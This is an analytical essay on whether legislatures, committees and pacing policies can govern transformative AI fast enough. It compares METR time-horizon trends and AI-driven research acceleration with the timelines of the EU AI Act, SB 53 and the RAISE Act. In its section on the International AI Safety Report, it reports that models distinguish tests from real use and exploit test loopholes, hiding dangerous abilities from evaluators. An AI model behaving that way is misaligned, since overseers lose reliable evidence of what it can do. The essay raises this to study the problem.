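# Can debate, measured pacing and committee oversight govern transformative AI, or are they too slow?

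## What is proposed, and what the objection says

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company policies and institutions through which people shape the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most of it runs on deliberation. A legislature holds hearings and votes; an expert panel takes evidence and reports; a company board reviews a product before release; an employee approves an action before a machine carries it out. These procedures are slow partly by design, since hearing objections before acting is how they catch mistakes, and since governments hold powers that can do great harm in a hurry. The dispute is over whether that slowness, tolerable and often useful with earlier technologies, becomes disabling with AI. (AI researchers also use the word "debate" for a training method in which models argue against each other. That method has no part in the dispute, which concerns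 argument among people.)

### The terms

Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines "transformative AI" as AI that sets off a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* reports that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers also use the term for changes on the scale of electricity or the combustion engine. The dispute about slow institutions concerns change on roughly the scale of the industrial revolution, because existing institutions have already come through a change on the scale of electricity.

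*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, distinguishes between definitions that describe a technology, those that describe its place in society, and those used to regulate it. "Transformative AI" belongs to the second kind because it defines AI by its effects and leaves open how the system works. No laboratory test can therefore show that a given model qualifies, and people might agree that transformative AI had arrived only when the transformation was well under way. This makes the term nearly useless as a condition in a statute, although it is good for stating what is at stake.

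"Frontier AI" is easier to apply. It means the most capable general models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the phrase for this purpose but adds that governance should not focus only on these models. The set of frontier models changes with every major release, so a rule that lists them by name will soon be out of date unless somebody keeps revising it.

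"Recursive self-improvement" means AI systems doing the work of building more capable successors. In an older version of the idea, a single program improves itself. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists one such program, a minimal "seed AI", among the imagined routes to advanced AI. The term is also used more loosely for models that write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results a company uses to make its next model, with as much or as little human direction as the company chooses. Progress may then quicken, since each generation would shorten the work on the next, though scarce chips and slow experiments could hold it back.

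### Three claims and one objection

Someone who trusts deliberate processes may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that people can make the rules for AI step by step. This approach, called incremental governance, means passing a limited rule, watching its results and correcting it in the next round, so that nobody has to foresee the technology's whole course. It owes much to the political scientist Charles Lindblom. According to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), Lindblom combined small changes to the status quo with continual adjustment among the parties a decision is likely to affect, and he acknowledged that small changes can add up to large ones.

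A bolder claim is that companies and governments can keep frontier development slow enough for institutions to follow. Such a policy is usually called pacing. It may involve delaying a release, suspending a training run or agreeing to limit computing power, so that safeguards and rules can catch up.

The most ambitious claim is that people can keep the final say indefinitely, through committees that must consent to major steps and through approval rights over what individual systems do. This kind of oversight requires a stop button and a person who understands what the system is doing well enough to know when to press it. The closest precedent in the older literature is a remark by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Genus and Stirling quote him as writing that learning by trial and error "requires mutual co-ordination between disparate interest groups sharing power, each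 having a veto". Collingridge had human organisations in mind. A large power station takes years to build, so whoever holds a veto over it has time to think.

The claims support one another. Making rules step by step requires enough time between steps to see results, and pacing would provide that time. A right of approval is useful only while its holders can understand what they are approving, which gets harder as systems become more capable. But someone can consistently favour gradual rule-making and think a deliberate slowdown unworkable, and an argument against one claim does not necessarily count against the others.

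The objection, in its simplest form, is that the important decisions will have to be made before these processes finish, or that machines will make them. In the first case, people lose control because they decide too late. A company releases a model while the bill that would have governed it is still in committee, and by the time of the vote a good part of the economy depends on the product. In the second, they lose control because no person makes the decision. An AI system running a computer network or a research programme makes thousands of small choices that add up to something important, and the committee finds out from the logs. The complaint about timing also comes from inside the industry. Amodei, the head of the frontier company Anthropic, makes it in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), with the US Congress as his example.

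A law that arrives two years after a product may still work well enough if the harm builds slowly and can be undone. The objection that oversight is too slow succeeds only if the harm is quick or irreversible and the process could not have started earlier or run faster. Those conditions may hold for a model that helps people build weapons but not for a biased hiring tool.

### The Collingridge dilemma

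Both sides of the dispute draw on an argument from Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge observed that to control a technology sensibly, people must know what harm it does and still be able to change it. These conditions are rarely met at the same time. Early on, designers can change a technology easily, but nobody knows enough about its consequences to justify interfering. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from the book.

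*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a young technology is still changing and that many of its effects arise only when people deploy it at scale and arrange their lives around it. Even a well-funded study of the prototype would miss those effects, so the early ignorance is not just due to a lack of research. Control is lost later because groups with a stake in the working technology fight to keep it.

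Collingridge called the later condition entrenchment. He thought competition made it worse, because rivals race to perfect the same design and stop looking at alternatives. He also blamed scale and experts who grow dogmatic about the technology that employs them. Genus and Stirling list the features by which he recognised a technology too large to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He drew these from tower blocks, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, but the data centres in which companies train frontier models seem to share them. The comparison is imperfect because the model itself is software, which its maker can retrain or withdraw far more cheaply than anyone can alter a reactor.

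*Social Control of Technological Risks* pairs this with a related argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries, which starts from uncertainty rather than the age of the technology. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely take, and those who profit from fishing press the authorities to allow a larger catch. The authorities therefore tend to allow too much fishing. Something similar could happen with AI when the company that stands to gain from a release also holds much of the evidence on whether it is safe.

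Taken strictly, the dilemma implies that no society could ever control the risks of any technology. The UCLA article rejects that conclusion because, over the past forty years, industrial countries cut many kinds of pollution and made flying very safe. The harms were often understood early, since a new machine can do harm through familiar mechanisms. A new engine, for example, still emits gases that chemists understand. Regulators still commonly started late. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before regulators began to cut emissions, though control then caught up.

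That is evidence against fatalism about slow institutions, but the article notes that catching up late counts as success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible loss occurs in the meantime. It also reports that risk management has gone badly with newly identified mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend heavily on how people respond to the technology, and with capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits the last description very well and arguably fits the other two. The good record with car exhaust therefore supports the case for gradual rule-making less than it first seems to.

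Collingridge's remedy was to rely less on foresight, keep several options open and prefer technologies with low fixed costs, so that people could discover mistakes quickly and correct them without ruinous expense. Defenders of small steps can fairly cite him in support. Yet Genus and Stirling also report his view that people should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. If some steps in AI development are of that kind, his advice would be not to take them, which is much more drastic than what supporters of incremental governance usually recommend.

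### The pacing problem, and pacing

Legal scholars reached a related idea, the pacing problem, by starting from institutions. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The standard treatment is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert.

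Because of this lag, a rule can stay in force after the facts behind it have changed. In 1958, when carcinogens seemed rare, the US Congress banned every food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon detected traces of carcinogens in most ordinary foods. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts refused to let them, and Congress didn't change the law until 1996. A sound procedure can also rule on conditions that no longer exist. When a US appeals court ruled in the Microsoft antitrust case in 2001, the conduct at issue was six years old, which the judges described as close to an eternity in the computer industry.

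Andrew Askland's introduction to the 2011 volume explains why such gaps matter. He writes that regulations often address a technology as it is at one moment, and gives the example of privacy rules whose wording soon fails to cover new practices. Legislators and judges who misunderstand the facts cannot find suitable principles or apply the ones they have. Peter French goes further in the foreword and warns that the lag, if people let it increase, will grow exponentially until law and ethics look like antiques. He does not measure the lag, and his warning is better read as a call to action than as a forecast.

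Writers often conflate the pacing problem with the Collingridge dilemma. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), for instance, cites Collingridge as a source for the pacing problem. If a legislature could pass any law overnight, the pacing problem would disappear, but the Collingridge dilemma would remain because members still would not know which law to pass. If they had perfect foresight but kept the same procedures, the dilemma would disappear and the pacing problem would remain. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Testing and disclosure reduce ignorance but do not shorten the legislative process.

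Thierer, in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), complains that talk of both ideas suggests technological determinism, the notion that technology advances whatever society does. The complaint has some merit, because people at companies decide to train larger models, and they or their governments could decide otherwise.

The pacing problem is easy to confuse with pacing. The problem is that rules lag behind technology, and pacing, the policy of slowing the technology down, is one possible response. The legal scholars who identified the problem mostly proposed other responses, and neither French nor Marchant proposes pacing. French wanted legal structures that keep the common interest in view without hindering innovation. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, favours soft law, meaning guidelines, codes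 and standards that have no direct legal force. He concedes that companies will be reluctant to follow guidelines that cut into their profits, but defends soft law as the least bad tool available. The title of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" refers to the policy.

### Three speeds

"AI moves too fast" can refer to three speeds. The first is how fast capability grows, which researchers often express as a doubling time, the period in which a measured ability doubles. The second is how fast AI spreads through society as firms, public agencies and households adopt it and reorganise their work around it. The third is how fast a running system acts, and software can perform thousands of operations in the time a person needs to read one of them. *Advanced AI Governance* draws part of this distinction when it separates technical questions, such as when and by what path capabilities will develop,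 from questions about who will build and deploy the systems.

Each speed calls for its own kind of oversight. The growth of capability should be overseen by those who can act before a model's release: outside testers with access to unreleased models, legislators who set conditions on developers, and boards that can block it. They work over months and years. Pacing, where anyone attempts it, targets the speed of capability growth.

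Governing the spread of AI falls to ordinary government institutions. Medical regulators, employment tribunals, courts and statistical offices can watch its effects build up in their own fields and correct the rules as they learn. Incremental governance has its best chance here because adoption can be slow. A hospital, for example, may take years to change its procedures around a model that passed the medical examinations long before. But the product can also become entrenched, and officials who wait for complete evidence may find that the hospital can no longer work without it.

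A committee cannot meet between two actions of a running system. Control at that speed depends on what people decide beforehand: the system's permissions and spending limits, the conditions under which it stops automatically, and the points at which it must wait for a person. But Amin and colleagues report that human oversight breaks down when the tempo is high and outputs are opaque, with tired reviewers starting to approve whatever comes. The mechanism is plausible, but their preprint takes the claim second-hand from other studies and is mostly devoted to promoting their own audit scheme, so it establishes little about how fast is too fast.

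Confusing the speeds leads to bad arguments on both sides. Traffic law takes years to write and drivers react in about a second, but the law works because it settles in advance what drivers may do. So critics are wrong to conclude, as they sometimes do, that legislation is futile because some systems act in milliseconds. Defenders can make the opposite mistake of taking comfort from slow adoption, when the worry is that one user could do serious harm with a model before most firms had bought a licence.

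Recursive self-improvement would link two of the speeds. If AI systems did most of the research, how fast they worked would begin to determine how fast capability grew, and legislators and testers might lose some of the months they rely on. AI could still spread through society as slowly as before. The whole acceleration might happen inside a company, before any product reached the public and before a medical or employment regulator had anything to inspect.

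## How fast AI is moving, and how long institutions take

Researchers have measured the growth of AI capability more closely than the other speeds described above, although nearly all their data come from software and research tasks. Nobody keeps a comparable measure for government, but the dates on which legislatures proposed and passed AI laws are public, so one can work out how the time was spent.

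### What a time horizon measures

The figure that people quote most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the "time horizon": the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to a model several times over, then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

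p(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish several times faster than people do. A model's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are based on people new to the project. Someone who already knew it would often finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon often represents less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

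Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a doubling time describes the trend. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) in a year. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and got different doubling times for different starting years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

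| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Later reading, mid-2026 | about 4 months | 8 times |

Using a doubling time of 89 days instead of four months doubles the yearly growth. Four months is the safer figure to use, because the 89-day figure is the least reliable of the four. It describes the trend since 2024, which rests on fewer models, and METR gives no range for it, while the trend since 2023 has a range of 107 to 161 days. It also depends on the choice of tasks, since the old task set gave 109 days for the same period. With the new tasks, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepens the line between them.

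### Why METR distrusts its newest values

Since May 2026, METR's chart has included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added it with the result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose time horizon it could only put at 16 hours or more.

METR is running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of them. The other times are estimates. When a model solves nearly everything, the task length at which its success would drop to one half lies at or beyond the longest tasks, so the fitted curve's estimate of that length depends on a handful of results. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged set "nearly saturated".

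In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that interval matches METR's central estimate for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. If horizons double every four months, going from the bottom to the top would take more than a year. The two models took largely the same tasks, so METR can probably rank them with more confidence than the interval implies. Cotra still thinks the direction is clear. In January she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and by early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

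There are biases as well as noise. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that errors in the human task times may inflate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for them might cut those horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything between no cut and 60%. On an exponential trend, even a 60% cut would delay the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about five months.

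*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, supports that reading. It carried the uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans through the whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The author is pseudonymous and AI wrote nearly all the code, so the reanalysis itself needs checking. It also didn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong. The doubling time matters more for governance than the length of the horizons, and it seems to be the more reliable estimate.

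On 20 November 2026, METR published longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities still improve exponentially while judgement lags behind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, and METR's time horizon chart is based largely on such problems.

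### The Epoch index

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index, by estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports growth of 14 points a year since late 2024 according to Epoch, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's in-house version of the index.

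The index has climbed in a nearly straight line while horizons have doubled repeatedly. Both can describe the same progress, because an index point has no natural unit. If each doubling of the horizon is worth about five points, three doublings a year is the same as 15 points a year. The shape of each curve depends on the scale chosen, so the straight line is not evidence against exponential growth, nor is the exponential evidence that AI is speeding up.

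Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress has sped up. The researchers fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A change of method like this can raise the pace once without causing any further rise. Public data up to the spring of 2026 are therefore consistent with progress speeding up around 2024 and then continuing at the new pace.

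### How much of the research AI now does

A second acceleration, if there is one, should appear first inside the companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate which work Claude had led, and the percentages do not measure how much sooner the next model arrived.

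Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company concedes that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain, because it counts lines of code. Anthropic also tested its models' judgement by picking 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asking the models what they would have done next. Its best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude is getting better at spotting researchers' wrong turns, but it is still far from replacing the person who decides the direction of the research.

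Such numbers don't translate directly into faster progress because of a rule in computing called Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If 80% of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of about 3.6. Even if that 80% became instantaneous, the job would speed up only fivefold, because people would still do the rest at the old speed. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

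The best evidence on the overall acceleration comes from METR, an outside assessor that spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, gives a central estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, according to extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

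The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size, because only a speed-up that comes from AI can reinforce itself. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year across the industry, according to Epoch estimates cited in CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the first suspected cause, did not produce the acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that AI's growing role in the research could account for about 80% of it.

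Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, it would be strange for the company's models to improve only twice as fast. Amdahl's law explains part of the discrepancy, and employees probably also overestimate their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) had objected in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that the company's staff survey provided "little evidence" about the overall level of risk, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions, among other things.

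There are good reasons to treat the doubling as tentative. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had also been more cautious only weeks earlier. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts that the company set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Its August risk report placed its models short of that threshold. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a release) put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as Mowshowitz notes. Both positions are compatible with METR's range, but they show how much the estimate depends on who makes it and when.

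The shape of the curve also leaves room for doubt. According to Rodriguez, the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. A one-time improvement in tools would produce a single bend like this, while explosive recursive self-improvement would keep bending the line upwards. One year of scores from one company is not enough to distinguish the two. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

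OpenAI's data suggest slower progress. In *Research acceleration*, a November update, the company estimates that agents (models that carry out multi-step jobs by themselves) completed 23% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. According to iXBT, OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models.

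Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to argue that tidy benchmarks have misled forecasters. He is right that agents perform below the level those benchmarks suggest. In October, OpenAI's agents managed about half of tasks lasting two to four hours, while METR had credited a model from the spring with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It is less clear how fast agents are improving. A rough fit of METR's curve to OpenAI's four percentages suggests that the length of task agents complete half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. Naam bases his case on the length they complete 80% of the time, and extending the same curve to that level gives hardly any growth, from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents seem to be getting much better at sometimes finishing a long job and only slightly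 better at dependably finishing a short one. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so these figures could overstate or understate the trend.

A doubling time of four to five months on technical tasks is a reasonable working figure for comparing AI progress with the pace of institutions. The doubling time may be getting shorter inside at least one company. Reliability and judgement are improving more slowly, and nobody has a good measure of either.

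### The stages of a governance cycle

Suppose a new model turns out to be unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Before any rule can help, somebody has to notice. Investigators then have to determine whether the model or a skilled user was mainly responsible. Officials, companies and critics deliberate about what to do, and a legislature or an agency decides. It then has to put the decision into effect by writing guidance, hiring staff and giving companies time to comply. After that, officials have to enforce the rule against those who don't comply and, once results are in, correct whatever it got wrong.

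The first five stages make up the response time, the period from the first sign of a problem to a measure that takes effect. Any of these stages can be the slow one, and a remedy aimed at the wrong stage will save no time. People who complain that government is slow usually picture the middle stages, the hearings and the votes.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes measuring governance delay as three separate lags. It is about robots, but the method applies to AI more broadly. Observational lag runs until a technology's effects become reliably visible, institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, and distributive lag runs until help reaches the workers or regions that lost out. The paper also gives a useful rule for deciding when a response has occurred. A new enforceable obligation, a formal regulatory review or money actually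 paid out counts, but a minister's statement or a preliminary consultation does not.

Liu also wants to know how much of the field a response covers, because a regulator can react quickly to the few systems it knows about and miss the rest. He supplies no measured lags, and people will disagree about when a signal was "verified", which is the point he measures from. For legislation, it is easier to measure from the formal proposal, but this makes institutions look faster because it leaves out earlier work. The European Commission, for instance, had appointed an expert group on AI in 2018 and published a white paper in 2020, well before it proposed a law.

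### Where the time goes

The table compares three AI laws with two quicker measures. SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York both require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act is much broader, so its parts have separate rows. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, include the human oversight required by Article 14.

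| Measure | Proposed | Decided | Takes effect | Proposal to decision | Decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | Duties August 2025, enforcement powers August 2026 | 37 months | 14 months for duties, 26 for enforcement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 37 months | 42 months |
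| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 37 months | 50 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 9 months | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 9 months | 12 months |
| EU Omnibus, amending the AI Act | November 2025 | Mid-2026 | July 2026 | 8 months in all | (included) |
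| US Executive Order 14110 | No public draft | October 2023 | January 2024 | None | 3 months |

Preparing for an AI law often takes longer than debating it. The EU's high-risk rules will take longer to go from the vote to the date they apply than they took to go from proposal to vote. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act about three months after its introduction. The governor then took six more months to negotiate changes and sign it, and companies got another year to prepare. The debate lasted longer than the preparation only in California and for the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

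After a vote, companies may still have to wait for technical standards that explain how to comply. A hospital supplier that must document how its software reaches decisions, for example, needs to know what documentation is adequate. European standards bodies were late in writing these standards, which was a main reason for the postponement. Even if the legislature had deliberated twice as fast, companies would still have had to wait for the standards.

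Time spent deliberating can also improve a law. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added them during the negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made them a central subject. If the EU had passed its first draft within a year, the law would have covered hiring software and medical devices but not the models that now cause most of the concern, and the EU would have had to amend it.

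The nine months listed for California understate how long the state took. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. California therefore took 23 months from the first bill to put a rule into effect. The table also leaves out every bill that failed, and the response time for the problems those bills addressed is still growing, so any average taken from enacted laws will make legislatures look faster than they are.

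Even so, the time from proposal to first duties varies widely. California took 12 months. The EU took about 45 months to reach the AI Act's first bans and 51 to reach its duties for general-purpose models. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in California's 12 months. The EU's 51 months began under the slower seven-month trend and cover about eight doublings. A law can still be useful despite a mismatch of this size, because a duty to publish a safety plan applies equally to models with two-hour and two-day horizons, although a rule that specified what the model could do would have become outdated.

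### The fast cases

The two quick measures show that governments can move in months. The Commission proposed the Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, in November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. Liu gives the new dates from the amended text. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, had predicted in 2025 that the Act would be difficult to amend.

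However, this amendment was unusually easy to pass quickly. It postponed duties, so for those duties companies had nothing to prepare and regulators had nothing to enforce. Negotiators also faced a hard deadline, because the old duties would have started to apply without an agreement. Legislators trying to impose a new burden in eight months would have neither advantage. The episode is good evidence that the EU can loosen a law quickly, but weak evidence that it can tighten one at the same speed.

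A US president can issue an executive order without waiting for Congress. President Biden signed Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. That is faster than any statute in the table. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Because the next president can revoke an order just as quickly, companies have less reason to reorganise their work around it.

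### The delay before anyone decides

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts prepare with advisers from over 30 countries, treats the mismatch mainly as a shortage of evidence. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks "is slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm. This is Collingridge's dilemma applied to AI, with an added complication. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so evaluators can miss a dangerous ability even when they look for it.

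The report, which appears about once a year, is itself an example of the problem. The February 2026 edition states that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. That figure is not wrong, because "reliably" is a stricter standard than METR's 50% success rate. But in the same month METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart with an estimate of 12 hours, and if horizons double every four months, they will grow about eightfold before the next edition. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations, so its readers still have to deliberate and decide.

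The speed-up at Anthropic shows roughly how long it can take to notice a change in the pace of AI. The company's scores began to climb faster around October 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic published figures suggesting that AI was speeding up its work, but in August it still judged its threshold unmet. METR's estimate came out in November, about 13 months after the change began. That is longer than California needed to pass a bill and bring it into force. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since nobody can recognise a new trend from one or two models. It also arose because the strongest evidence concerned models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed. Much of the evidence remains redacted.

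## When a delay becomes too long: the argument and its arithmetic

A process that takes two years is fast enough for a danger that takes five years to develop, but too slow for one that takes six months. Whether a measured delay is too long therefore depends on the warning time, meaning the time between the alarm and the harm.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument that deliberation is too slow has four premises:

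1. AI capability will grow very fast.
2. Some of the outcomes it makes possible cannot be undone.
3. Institutions have a minimum response time.
4. For some of the irreversible outcomes, that minimum is longer than the warning.

If all four premises are true, institutions that wait for the alarm will be too late to prevent some irreversible harm. The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on whether institutions need more time to respond than the warning gives them. Someone can accept that AI progress is extremely fast and still reject the conclusion, because a regulator with enough notice can act in time.

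### Forethought's version

The research group Forethought has published one of the most developed versions of this argument. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

The argument starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling roughly tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, so each year companies could run about 25 times as many AI "researchers" as the year before. This has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI's contribution rivals that of all human researchers, the total starts to grow at the AI rate.

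Making a century of progress in a decade takes more than ten times the effort, because easy discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse model both effects and calculate that effort must grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, but effort still grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

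This apparently overwhelming surplus is a surplus of thinking, which will not make drug trials or particle accelerators run faster. The paper allows for this by requiring ten times more research effort, but that factor is an assumption. Its better argument is that average progress does not depend on the slowest field. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly while medicine lagged. Rapid progress in one field with dangerous applications would be enough for the argument about governance.

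To show what such a pace would mean for decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In that version, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Robert Kennedy's later judgement that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier than the one his brother's government reached.

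The Cuban example is weaker than it looks, since faster work by physicists would not have made diplomats negotiate ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this and offer a second version, in which technology changes as much as it really did but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This comparison is more useful because the complaint is that technology would accelerate while the people who govern it would not.

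They also argue that many of the resulting decisions would be hard to reverse. A dictator with a loyal automated army would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might desert him. The first country to build industry in space might claim resources that nobody could later take back. Institutions usually learn by trial and error, which works only if they can undo their errors. They add that people can't leave every such problem to a wiser future AI, because some problems would arrive before it did, and some agreements, such as one to share power, are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

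MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of a minimum response time in an emergency in a footnote. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

The paper claims only that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with fast progress, not that fast progress is worse than slow progress. It concludes that people should prepare now. "Struggle to keep up" is too vague to test, and estimates of how much warning people would have and how long they would take to respond would make it less vague.

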